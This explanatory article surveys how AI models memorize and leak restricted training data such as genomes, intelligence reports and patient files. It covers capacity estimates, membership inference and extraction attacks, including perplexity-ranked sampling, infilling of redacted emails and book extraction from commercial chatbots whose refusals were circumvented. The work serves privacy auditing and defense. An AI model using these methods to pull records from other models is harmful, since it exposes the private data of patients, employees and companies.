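# How trained models can leak the restricted data they were trained on

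## Restricted data and the ways a trained model can expose it

Restricted data are data whose holder limits who may see or use them, whether for privacy, secrecy, ownership or safety. In US law, the capitalized term "Restricted Data" has a much narrower meaning and refers only to nuclear information. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes a continuum of restriction that runs from data in the public domain to highly classified information, with several arrangements in between.

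Human genomes are a standard example of private data. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps many of them under controlled access, which means researchers must apply to use them. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) reminded users that they may not pass the data to anyone not named in the application. Intelligence reports are secret, and agencies divide them up so that each analyst sees only what the job requires. A drug company's internal research reports are proprietary, and are most valuable while competitors lack them. The Fortune article *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives both of these examples. Hazardous data, the least familiar kind, include datasets that link the genetics of viruses to traits such as how easily a virus spreads or how well it evades the immune system.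 Many biosecurity researchers want to keep these datasets off the open internet.

Restrictions like these were designed to control copies of files. A holder could keep track of the data by tracking the files and the people who opened them. But once an AI model has been trained on the files, people can copy, share, rent out or steal the model without touching them. "Feed it enough, it knows too much," said Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst whom German interviewed.

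A model can use a document without being trained on it. In the systems that German describes, software fetches a document from a walled-off library, the model uses it to answer a question, and the system can delete the exchange when the session ends. The model itself does not change, and an analyst of Iraq gets a library with no files on China. Training one model on all the files removes that separation. Brian Raymond, another former CIA analyst, told Fortune that compartmentalization then "goes out the window". Raymond's company prepares documents for the look-up systems, so he has an interest in the comparison, but training would remove the separation regardless of his business. The US military has still been willing to consider training, the riskier option. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan under which companies such as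 OpenAI and xAI would train models on classified material inside accredited data centres. Until then, models could read such material but not learn from it.

### Restricting data to limit what models can do

Holders of genomes and intelligence reports worry about what the data contain, while holders of virus data more often worry about what a model trained on the data can do, such as predict a property or write working code.

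The case for restricting data on these grounds rests on a few experiments in which removing data weakened a model's capabilities or adding data back restored some of them (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, 2026). The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data, and it did noticeably worse on virus-related tests. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans), and it did poorly at predicting how well variants of human viruses would function. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors later trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans. It became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and at identifying variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity.

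More than 100 researchers have endorsed a proposal to control a narrow band of biological data and leave the rest open. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), this is urgent because nobody can recall a dataset from the open web, and someone else can take a finished model and train it on data its developer left out. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to such data, but that nobody should post it where downloads can't be traced.

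The National Academies are more doubtful. In their view, nobody can identify in advance the few data points whose removal would block a dangerous prediction without also blocking useful ones close to it, because it is hard to work out which features of the training data lead a neural network to a given prediction. The alternative is to exclude large swaths of data, which they call impractical. Bloomfield and colleagues grant part of this. Their scheme assumes that laboratory measurements of what viruses do matter more than sequences do, but several existing models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach generalizes well enough, the scheme will need revision. The dispute also matters for leakage, because if nobody can trace a capability to particular records, it is hard to tell what a trained model retained from them.

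### What training leaves in the weights

The weights are the numbers that training sets inside a model. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model without supervision. Training starts with weights that predict badly. A program feeds the model a piece of the training data, measures how far off its prediction was, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the model assigns sensible probabilities. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of the phrase "The dog barked at the", for which a trained language model may give "cat" a higher probability as the next word than "chair" or "moon".

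A separate rule then turns those probabilities into text without changing the model's weights. If the rule always picks the most likely word, the same prompt gives the same output each time, barring small differences in hardware and settings. If it picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities, "Harry" will sometimes be followed by "Potter" and sometimes by "Truman".

A trained model does not store its training data as files or rows that someone could look up. An engineer can point to the ones and zeros that make up an ordinary text file, but Lemley and Cooper write that even the people who built a model typically cannot say which pieces of information it retains or where. Some information about particular documents does remain. For certain passages, the model assigns such a high probability to one continuation that it reproduces the original word for word or nearly so, which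 researchers call memorization. The writer Ted Chiang likened ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG (a compressed image) of the web. Cooper and Grimmelmann, in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), amended the comparison by noting that parts of the image are perfectly sharp.

Lawyers disagree about whether a model that encodes its training data counts as a copy of it. In November 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of copyrighted song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself a copy of the photographs at issue. In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) side with the English court. They accept that a model encodes information about its training data but deny that this makes it a copy, comparing it to an encrypted PDF for which nobody has the key. They also object that attempts to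 extract text from models rely on a lot of prior knowledge. For example, researchers extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting with other passages from the book.

For someone guarding restricted data, the legal label matters less than how much of the data an outsider must already have to extract the rest. An outsider who needs half of a patient's file to obtain the other half is a smaller threat than one who can start from nothing. Any measurement of leakage therefore has to include how much the outsider needs at the start.

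### Records, facts about records, and capability

A record is one item in a dataset, such as a document, a patient's genome or a measurement. In the most obvious kind of leak, someone recovers a record exactly or almost exactly from the model.

A model can leak facts about its training records without revealing the records themselves. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists several kinds of such leaks in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. In membership inference, an attacker judges whether a particular record was in the training set. If the training set came from a study of people with a rare disease, learning that a neighbour's record was in it amounts to learning the diagnosis. In attribute inference, the attacker already knows part of a record and works out a sensitive missing field. In property inference, the attacker learns about the dataset as a whole, such as what fraction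 of the people in it share some trait. If the trait were having dropped out of a drug trial, a company might mind that more than the exposure of any single record.

Capability is different again, because training is usually meant to pass it on. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the distinction by dividing what a model contains into information about the specific dataset and information about the process that generated the data. A model with only the second kind could predict the toxicity of a new compound without holding the measurements for any compound the company had tested.

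A hospital's privacy officer cares most about protecting records and the facts about them. If a model learns to read scans and nobody can recover a patient's record from it, the officer has done the job well, and the spread of that capability is the benefit for which patients lent their data. A biosecurity officer has almost the opposite priorities. Whether a given viral sequence was in the training set matters little, but a model that can predict which changes would make a virus spread faster is harmful even if every training record stays hidden. For this reason, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes sorting the tools themselves by risk and vetting their users. Companies and spy agencies have reason to worry about records, facts about them and capabilities. A rival with a model that designs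 the same drugs hardly needs a company's lab reports, while a list of informants' names is damaging if the list itself leaks.

### What an outsider has to work with

"Outsider" here means anyone the holder has not cleared for the data, which can include the holder's own colleagues. What an outsider can learn depends heavily on what they have access to.

Someone who has the model's weights is in the strongest position, because they can test the model without limit, look inside it, train it further, and ignore any filter the developer put around it. Some developers publish their weights, as Meta does with its Llama models, and thieves may steal others.

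Query access means someone can send inputs to a model and see its outputs without holding its weights. Customers of commercial chatbots have this kind of access. The model's holder still has some defences. Lemley and Cooper point out that a product can withhold a passage from its users even though the underlying model has memorized it. The holder can also log queries or cap their number. A controlled model is one whose weights are secure and whose holder limits its users and outputs.

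Someone who has only published outputs, such as a table of predictions or an artificial dataset that a model generated, is in the weakest position because they cannot query the model further. Official statistics still give some reason for caution. NIST reports that researchers showed an attacker can rebuild individual records from published aggregates, and that a large study of this risk led the US Census Bureau to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change a published result. This precedent is only suggestive, because it involved statistics rather than the outputs of a trained model.

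People can also move from one position to another. An outsider who makes enough queries may be able to train an imitation of the model on its answers, which is called distillation, and would then have the imitation's weights. Combining the three things that can leak with the three positions gives nine questions.

| What may leak | Outsider holds the weights | Outsider has query access | Outsider has only published outputs |
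|---|---|---|---|
| Records | How much of the training data can a patient attacker recover, and how much of each record must the attacker already have? | Do filters and query limits prevent recovery, or only make it more expensive? | Do datasets that a model generates contain recognizable pieces of the originals? |
| Facts about records | Does a look inside the model settle whether a named person's record was in the training set? | How sure can an attacker be from the answers alone, and about which people? | Can an artificial dataset reveal who was in the real one? |
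| Capability | What could someone do with the data that they could not do with the weights? | How many answers does a good imitation need, and how good does it get? | Can a stranger train an equally able model on published labels and examples? |

### The claim in two versions

All nine questions relate to the claim that restrictions on data hold only as long as the models trained on those data stay under control.

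The strong version of the claim is that losing control of the model equals losing the data. Some institutions already behave as if this were true. All of Us, an NIH programme that holds health and genetic data from volunteers, lets researchers build models inside its secure workbench but forbids them to take the models out. The National Academies trace the rule to a fear of losing control over the data, and NIH applies similar reasoning to models trained on controlled-access genomes. These are precautions, though, and a precaution can be sensible even when nobody has measured the risk. As a general statement, the strong version fails wherever a large share of the records cannot be recovered from the weights, or wherever the data have a use that the model cannot serve, such as training a better model five years later.

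The weak version of the claim is that losing control of a model means losing some of the value of its training data. That value depends on the holder. A patient values confidentiality, a drug company values its lead over competitors, and a biosecurity officer values the fact that few people can do a certain thing. The weak version is almost certainly true, since a model that retained nothing of value from its training data would have been pointless to train. The claim is informative only when it includes amounts, such as the fraction of records an attacker recovers, how confidently the attacker can name a participant, or how close an imitation comes to the original.

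The strong version can also be too optimistic. Raw measurements of viral mutations are of little use to someone without the training to interpret them, but a model fitted to those measurements may do much of the interpreting. For hazardous data, leaking the model could be worse than leaking the dataset.

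## How much of its training data a model stores

A language model can often use general patterns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), but it can't predict a patient's file number this way, because no rule of grammar or medicine determines the digits. Training can reduce the error on those digits only by adjusting the weights until that particular context produces them. A single adjustment is usually too small to do this, but the adjustments add up if the model trains on the record repeatedly, either because the dataset contains copies of it or because the developer makes several passes over the data.

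The records that a model stores exactly are therefore often the unusual ones. Morris and colleagues trained a small model of 20 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) on English web text without duplicates, and found that it had memorized the passages with the rarest words most. Seventeen of the twenty most memorized passages contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, and the model could recite one Japanese passage in full from a single token. Patterns learned from English give little help in predicting Japanese, so the model had to store the Japanese text. Restricted datasets tend to contain a lot of unusual material, such as identifiers, rare diagnoses and raw measurements.

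Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, studied storage of data with no patterns by training models on 100,000 random strings of ones and zeros, some shown far more often than others. Larger models needed fewer showings to learn a string. Models also got better at memorizing with practice. When the researchers replaced all the strings with new ones partway through training, accuracy dropped to chance and then recovered much faster than it had first risen. Their largest one-layer model learned some of the new strings from a single showing. That model had only 57 million parameters and the strings were artificial, so the result can't be used to estimate a memorization rate for patient files, but it is a reason not to assume that a record is safe because a model saw it only once.

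### Completing a record from its opening

In the usual test for memorization, researchers give the model the first part of a passage from its training data (the prefix) and check whether it produces the rest (the suffix) word for word. If it does, they call the passage discoverably memorized. The test suits data holders who want to audit a model, since they have the records. Most outsiders don't have the exact opening of a record, so the test overstates the risk of a leak to them.

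In the classic study, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested the GPT-Neo models, which range from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They prompted the models with passages from their public training set, the Pile, and checked whether they reproduced the next 50 tokens, or about 25 words, exactly. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points. The models also reproduced passages more often when the training set contained more copies of them. Longer prompts raised the share too, from 33% with 50 tokens of context to 65% with 450 for the largest model.

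Those percentages are high partly because the researchers deliberately filled the test set with passages that occur many times in the Pile. From a random sample, they estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of the Pile. They also found that models of that size rarely memorized passages inserted only once.

Later work has confirmed that bigger models memorize more, but the rate varies widely between model families. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues repeated the test on other models and found that a 66-billion-parameter OPT model, trained on overlapping data with duplicates removed, reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) compared 20 open models from six families. Memorization rose steadily with size within a family, but rates differed between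 families by a factor of up to 100. StarCoder, which was built for code, completed nearly 10% of the sampled passages. OLMo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same size, which the researchers attributed to its larger training corpus.

Two of their other findings matter more for restricted data than the rates do. Some models could complete a memorized passage from less than half of the original prompt, so an outsider may need less of a record than the standard test supplies. Most of the models mainly memorized code and other rigidly structured text, but larger models in a family memorized proportionally more ordinary prose, which makes up most of the text in clinical notes and intelligence reports.

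### Many attempts instead of one

The test in its classic form lets the model answer once, always choosing the most likely token. Commercial chatbots usually sample at random instead, so a user can try again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a probability. Suppose that one sample yields the exact suffix with probability q. Then n independent samples all miss with probability (1 − q)^n, and at least one of them succeeds with probability

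1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q = 0.001, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, after 1,000 attempts and about 95% after 3,000. An auditor can calculate q without drawing all those samples by multiplying together the probabilities the model assigns to each token of the suffix given everything before it.

One of their examples shows how the single-answer test can miss a memorized passage. The model's top-ranked token matched the original for 36 tokens in a row. The next correct token ranked only second, so the single answer departed from the original there and never returned to it. With random sampling, the model produced the whole suffix 16.2% of the time, or about once in six attempts.

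Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia models on 10,000 emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, which were in the models' training data. A model with 2.8 billion parameters completed 1.3% of the emails in the single-answer test and about 9% with enough attempts. For a model with 12 billion parameters, the figure rose from about 3% to 16%.

The single-answer test can also overstate how much an outsider could extract. If the outsider wants to be 99.9% sure of getting a given passage, the smaller model's extraction rate matches that of the single-answer test only after more than 169 attempts per passage. A cap on queries therefore offers some protection. The outsider must also recognize the right answer among a thousand wrong ones. Someone who extracts a credit card number can try it out, but a drug company's unpublished measurement is much harder to check without repeating the experiment.

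The training method also matters. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, extended the formula to models that fill in blanks across a text instead of writing it from left to right. Given the same prefixes, these models leaked less personal information than next-token models.

### A ceiling on storage

Morris and colleagues measured how much information a model can hold in total, whereas prompting tests count the passages a model outputs. They trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences of 64 tokens, picking each token at random from a list of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so a sequence carries 704. Since random tokens follow no pattern, a model can predict them only by memorizing them. The better its predictions, the fewer bits someone with the model would need to record the dataset, and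 that reduction measures how much the model has stored.

The models stored small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so the models didn't use most of the extra bits to store data.

A repeat of the experiment used real text, where a model can also do well by learning general patterns. Models memorized passages until they reached their storage capacity. When trained on still more text, they stored less about each passage and relied more on general patterns.

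Morris and colleagues warn that the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter may not carry over to other datasets, architectures or training methods. Nguyen and colleagues got only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter with their unevenly repeated strings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the design of Morris and colleagues but used random labels, and reported 0.78 bits per parameter.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) think that estimates of this kind are too low, because earlier researchers trained their models too briefly and tuned them too little. They point to work by Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times but only 1 bit after 100 times. In their own experiments, they had models memorize up to 49,920 random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France". The width of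 the model (the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token) had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. However, the table that holds a list of numbers for every name grows with the number of facts, and they count it separately, so the result doesn't show that a complete model can store more than 3.6 bits per parameter.

### What fits and what does not

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold about 25 billion bits, or roughly 3 gigabytes. DNA has four letters, so each nucleotide takes 2 bits to write down, and a corpus of 8.8 trillion nucleotides takes 17.6 trillion bits, about 700 times what the model can hold. A better estimate of capacity would not close this gap, because a model that stores each parameter in 16 bits cannot hold more than 112 billion bits, and the corpus is more than 150 times larger than that. Genomes share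 long stretches with one another, so the corpus could be compressed to fewer than 2 bits per nucleotide, but it would have to shrink by that much to fit even within this upper limit.

This calculation shows that the model can't store the whole corpus, but not whether it stores any particular part. Those 25 billion bits could hold 12.6 billion nucleotides exactly, which is 0.14% of the corpus. If that 0.14% included the sequences somebody wanted to protect, perhaps because the corpus contained many copies of them, the model could leak them even though it can't store the rest.

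A restricted dataset may be much smaller. Three billion nucleotides, roughly the length of one human genome, take 6 billion bits to store. Whether they would fit in the same model depends on the estimate of how much it can store.

| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model | Would 6 billion bits fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random tokens | 3.6 | 25 billion bits | Yes, four times over |
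| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 14 billion bits | Yes |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts seen 100 times | 1 | 7 billion bits | Just |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random labels | 0.78 | 5.5 billion bits | Not quite |
| Nguyen and colleagues, unevenly repeated strings | 0.5–1 | 3.5–7 billion bits | Only near the top of the range |

Even if the data would fit, the model may not have stored them, because filling a model takes a lot of repetition. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, or about 250 passes over their largest dataset, and the model was still below capacity at the end. A developer who makes two or three passes over a set of genomes will not come close to filling the model.

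The restricted data also share the model's weights with everything else it learns, so later training can overwrite the data. When Nguyen and colleagues switched to training on new strings, their model lost its recall of the old ones. Some of that recall returned when they restored the earlier weights of only the layers that store particular strings.

Finally, a model can store a little information about every record without storing any record in full. In one of Morris and colleagues' experiments, a membership test scored 0.97, where 0.5 amounts to guessing and 1 is perfect, on a model from which they could not extract any passages. The amount stored can also differ greatly between records, which an average does not show. Lemley and Cooper note that memorization varies a good deal between works in the same model, and between versions of the same model.

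A model's limited capacity thus protects most of the records in a huge corpus. It offers little protection to a small dataset that a developer trains a large model on repeatedly, as a hospital or drug company might well do when adapting a general model to its own files.

### Telling memorization from a good guess

A model can also produce a training passage without having memorized it. As Morris and colleagues point out, a model that can do arithmetic will answer a sum correctly whether or not the sum was in its training data. When they trained models on a large enough set of text without duplicates, the models completed training passages no more often than passages outside the training data. They concluded that all the apparent extraction in that experiment came from general skill.

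In July 2026, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues replied in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that it can be good evidence if researchers make the right comparison. An output should count as extraction only if the model reproduces it more readily than similar text from outside the training set. Their simplest illustration is a prompt that contains a passage and asks the model to repeat it. Models repeat training passages almost perfectly, but they do just as well with new ones, so success at this task isn't evidence of memorization.

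More serious methods can fail in the same way. One published method searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a given sentence, and treats finding one as a sign that the model memorized the sentence. It worked on a famous quotation from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues got it to work equally well on a basketball player's remark from 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

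Their own test starts with control passages that match the training passages in source, format and length but that the model cannot have seen. For each control, they calculate the probability that the model generates the correct ending. They choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, say one in 1,000, and set a probability threshold that only that share of the controls exceeds. A training passage counts as memorized if its probability is above the threshold.

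Researchers tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before its training cutoff and 5,000 controls from entries dated after it. With endings of 10 tokens, the model completed 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the controls. A researcher who used no controls would have reported the full 7.5% as extraction, though the control rate was about a quarter of that. With endings of 50 tokens, the model completed 0.74% of the training passages and 0.04% of the controls, and the one control behind the 0.04% was text the model had probably seen. When the researchers set thresholds that let through only one control in 1,000, they found more memorization with the long endings (2.6%) than with the short ones (1.1%), although the raw completion rate was about ten times higher for the short endings.

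The two groups disagree less than it first appears. Morris and colleagues also compared seen and unseen passages and found no difference, so by the standard of Cooper and colleagues, their experiment is not evidence of memorization. This result does not generalize to every model, because the Wikipedia experiment did find a difference. Failing to extract a passage is also weak evidence that a model has not stored it, because a different prompt might succeed.

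A memorized passage can also be impractical to extract. The researchers tested books using a later book by the same author as the control. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but it would reproduce only 12.3% of the novel word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some of the remaining passages had probabilities near 10^−21. By the formula above, a 95% chance of generating such a passage requires about 3 × 10^21 attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 a second. These numbers apply to plain sampling, and a cleverer search can recover some improbable passages with far less computation.

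A hospital that wants to audit its model later should hold back a random selection of records before training to use as controls, because equally good ones will be hard to find afterwards. An outsider who claims to have extracted a patient's file will rarely have such controls.

### Code that behaves the same but reads differently

All of these tests look for matching text, but a programmer can rename a program's variables, reorder its steps or use another method and still get the same result. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases in which a model had stored what a piece of code does without storing its text.

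The researchers collected functions (short self-contained pieces of a program) from the training data of four open models, keeping those with logic that an owner might want to protect, such as fixed business rules. They gave each model a function's name and inputs, along with some of the preceding code, and let it write the rest. An AI coding agent then ran the original and the new version on about ten inputs and compared what they did. A function counted as functionally memorized if the two versions behaved the same at least 80% of the time but had little text in common, and if a reference model that had not trained on that data failed the same test.

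Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions, depending on the model and dataset, while the models had memorized 0.3% to 1.0% nearly word for word. A text comparison missed more than 90% of the functions that the agent flagged by running them. In one case, OLMo 3 32B thoroughly restructured a function, but its version still returned the same results as the original on 80% of the inputs, while the reference model's version matched on none.

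The reference models are the weak point of this design. Most were earlier versions of the same model with less programming training, so some of the later version's extra successes may be due to general skill. However, skill wouldn't let a model guess arbitrary fixed values. Meeus and colleagues also found more functional memorization where the training data contained many differently written versions of the same logic. A developer who removes only exact copies would leave those versions in place.

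If a model writes new code that uses a secret trading rule from its training data, the rule has leaked, even if the code copies no line of the original file. A filter that blocks matching text would not catch this leak.

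## Recovering training text by querying a model or reading its weights

Researchers who test for memorization can usually compare a model's output with its training data. An outsider without access to that data has to identify training records from the output. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers did this with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They prompted it with snippets of text from the internet, sorted through its output, and recovered individual training examples.

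Later attacks have mostly kept the same form, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*. The attacker generates many outputs from the model, ranks them by how likely each is to be memorized, and keeps the top ones. Researchers then check these against the training data to measure the attack's success. A real attacker can't make this check, so the usefulness of the list depends on how accurate the ranking is.

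### Telling a real record from an invented one

A model is usually more confident about text it trained on than about text it is making up, and attackers rank outputs by that confidence. The common measure is perplexity. If the model gives the n tokens of a passage the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each calculated from the tokens before it, the perplexity of the passage is

exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n).

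A model has a perplexity of 1 if it is certain of every token, and 10 if it gives equal probability to ten tokens at every step. Low perplexity suggests memorization, but a string like "123123123" also has low perplexity because it repeats. One correction is to compare the perplexity with how much an ordinary file-compression program can shrink the same text.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often this kind of ranking fails. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B (trained it further on a smaller dataset) on 8,438 conversations in which people book restaurants, trains and hotels. The conversations came from a public benchmark, but they resemble a company's customer records more than web text does. The model learned to summarize each customer's request in a structured format, with details such as the restaurant, the time and a phone number, and the researchers tried to extract those summaries.

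The researchers first gave the model no information about any customer and drew 10,000 samples. After they removed duplicates, about 14% of the summaries matched one in the training data. Ranking by perplexity and keeping the top 100 raised this to 26%, but the ranking still favoured stock details, such as the name of one noodle bar that came up hundreds of times. They therefore designed a score that measures how much the first part of a summary helps the model predict the rest, so a name the model would produce anywhere adds little to the score. With this score, 42% of the top 100 were correct. Even on this list, most of the bookings were invented, and an attacker would have had no way to tell which. A search that kept only the most probable outputs produced five summaries, all correct, but each held little more than one detail.

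An attacker who already knows part of a booking does much better. When the researchers supplied some of the details from a real summary, their best list was more than 70% correct for whole summaries and 100% correct for single details. Ranking candidates by plain perplexity did worse than ordering them randomly, because the genuine first half lowered the perplexity of every candidate, including those with the wrong ending.

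These figures may overstate how well the attack works. A summary counted as correct if it matched any training summary or part of one, so a summary such as "a train on Friday for two people" is likely to match somebody's booking by chance. The attack also requires the probability of each token, which some services hide.

Repetition explains much of what the attack did recover. The model trained on a new summary after every turn of a conversation, so a detail that a customer gave in the first of ten turns usually appeared in all ten summaries. Details given late appeared only once or twice and were harder to extract. Because of this, including more of a booking in the prompt initially made the attack less accurate, which is the opposite of the usual finding for web text. The model had learned the general pattern of bookings much better than any particular customer's booking. When it predicted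 the next detail, the right kind of detail ranked first 40% of the time with short prompts and 70% with long ones, but the right value, such as the actual time or place, ranked first only 20% to 30% of the time at any prompt length.

### Commercial models and famous books

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that training chatbots to follow instructions and refuse some requests did not stop them from reciting their training data. Two new attacks undid the effect of this training and recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other commercial models.

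OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the researchers compared outputs with a large collection of text that the models had probably trained on. They counted an output only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched the collection. Such a match is strong evidence that the passage was in the training data, since one that long almost never happens by accident. But the collection contained only text that the researchers could obtain, so they would not have counted a private record even if ChatGPT had reproduced it word for word. In the early version of the attack, the prompts were unrelated to the passages that came out. The attacker therefore didn't need to know any part of a record, but couldn't choose which record to get.

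In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract thirteen specific books from four commercial models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3), as they report in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They gave each model only the first sentence or so of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking until the model refused, the book ended or they reached a fixed limit on requests.

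Their measure of success was the share of the book's words that came back nearly verbatim and in the right order. A program first found all the runs of words that the output shared with the book. It joined runs separated by only a few words, and then discarded everything shorter than 100 words. Only the matching words in the remaining passages counted:

recall = matching words in long passages / words in the book.

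The 100-word minimum makes this a conservative measure. It excludes the many places where a model paraphrased the plot or reused the characters, and some copied text that came out in the wrong order.

The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Response to the opening request | Recall | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Refused, but its safeguards failed | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
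| GPT-4.1 | Refused, but its safeguards failed for one chapter | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | Complied | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

The researchers tuned the settings separately for each model, so the table does not rank the models. GPT-4.1's figure is low mostly because it refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more when they started again from later chapters. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced came to about 3,700 words.

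Researchers extracted more than 94% of each of *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These are among the most reprinted and quoted books in English. The researchers had also chosen most of their thirteen titles because an earlier study found that Llama 3.1 70B, a model with public weights, had memorized them heavily. Even so, most runs recovered 10% of the book or less. The method failed at the first step on all four models for *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance, and for a novel published in July 2025, which the researchers included as a control because the models could not have trained on it.

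A single document in a web-sized corpus is much more like *The Duchess War* than *Harry Potter*, and probably more obscure than either. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that a commercial model would reproduce a medical file someone posted online by mistake. It is better evidence about safeguards, since two of the models complied without any attempt to get around their defences and the other two could be made to comply. The researchers reported their findings to the companies in September 2025, and three months later the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

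Paying $120 to extract a text also makes more sense when the text is restricted. A novel extracted this way is a bad copy of a book that shops sell for less, but $120 would be a trivial price for a competitor's research report, which isn't for sale.

### Models trained on small private collections

For most data holders, models that have made several passes over a small collection are a better guide than models that recite novels.

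Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, studied diffusion models, which fill in blanks anywhere in a text. They confirmed Luo and colleagues' finding that these models leak less than ordinary ones when both get only the text before a missing item, but pointed out that an attacker can also supply the text after it. They fine-tuned two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, with five passes over 10,000 Enron emails, then blanked out only the email addresses or phone numbers.

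LLaDA filled in 40.5% of the addresses and 28.9% of the phone numbers exactly, and Dream filled in 10.8% and 35.8%. Before the fine-tuning, neither model recovered more than about 2% of the addresses or 0.3% of the phone numbers. Llama 2 7B, an ordinary model of similar size, recovered 35.9% of the addresses from the preceding text alone. That rose to about 50% when the attack generated 16 guesses and used the text after the gap to choose among them. Diffusion models are therefore not a safe alternative, though they did not leak the most in this comparison. Whole passages were far harder to recover. In a separate test on 10,000 passages of general text, every setup recovered the missing half exactly for less than 1% of passages.

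An attacker needs a redacted copy of the emails to do this. One may be available, because courts and regulators sometimes order organizations to release documents with the personal details blacked out. If the organization has also trained a model on the originals, anyone who can query the model can recover some of those details.

Wang and Asokan take the jump from 1.4% to 40.5% as proof that LLaDA was recalling real addresses and not guessing. The jump doesn't quite prove this for email addresses, because companies build them from people's names in a standard way. A model fine-tuned on company mail could learn the format and construct the address of anybody whose name appeared nearby. Phone numbers are better evidence, since the digits can't be worked out from a person's name, although a number in an email signature may recur in hundreds of messages. When the researchers trained LLaDA further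 on ordinary instructions, its recall of addresses fell but its recall of phone numbers hardly changed.

Two studies of hospital and clinic records reached very different results. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) used 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital to fine-tune models of 1 to 12 billion parameters to write a plan for each patient's follow-up care. Names appeared in the records the models read but not in the plans they learned to write. The researchers then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and checked whether it produced the name.

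Fine-tuning on the hospital's files rarely increased the number of names a model got right. The smallest Llama model got one name right before fine-tuning and one after. Gemma 3 12B got 51 right before it had seen the files and 40 after. It must have got those 51 right without the training records, perhaps because the names were common or could be worked out from the context. Without the comparison, a reader would have attributed all 40 to leakage.

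Szep and colleagues also found that a name's frequency in the discharge summaries explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the smallest model memorized them only when the researchers made each training adjustment about ten times larger. The researchers suspect that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than its frequency. If they are right, a name that occurs hundreds of times may be safe from extraction when predicting it doesn't help the model with its task.

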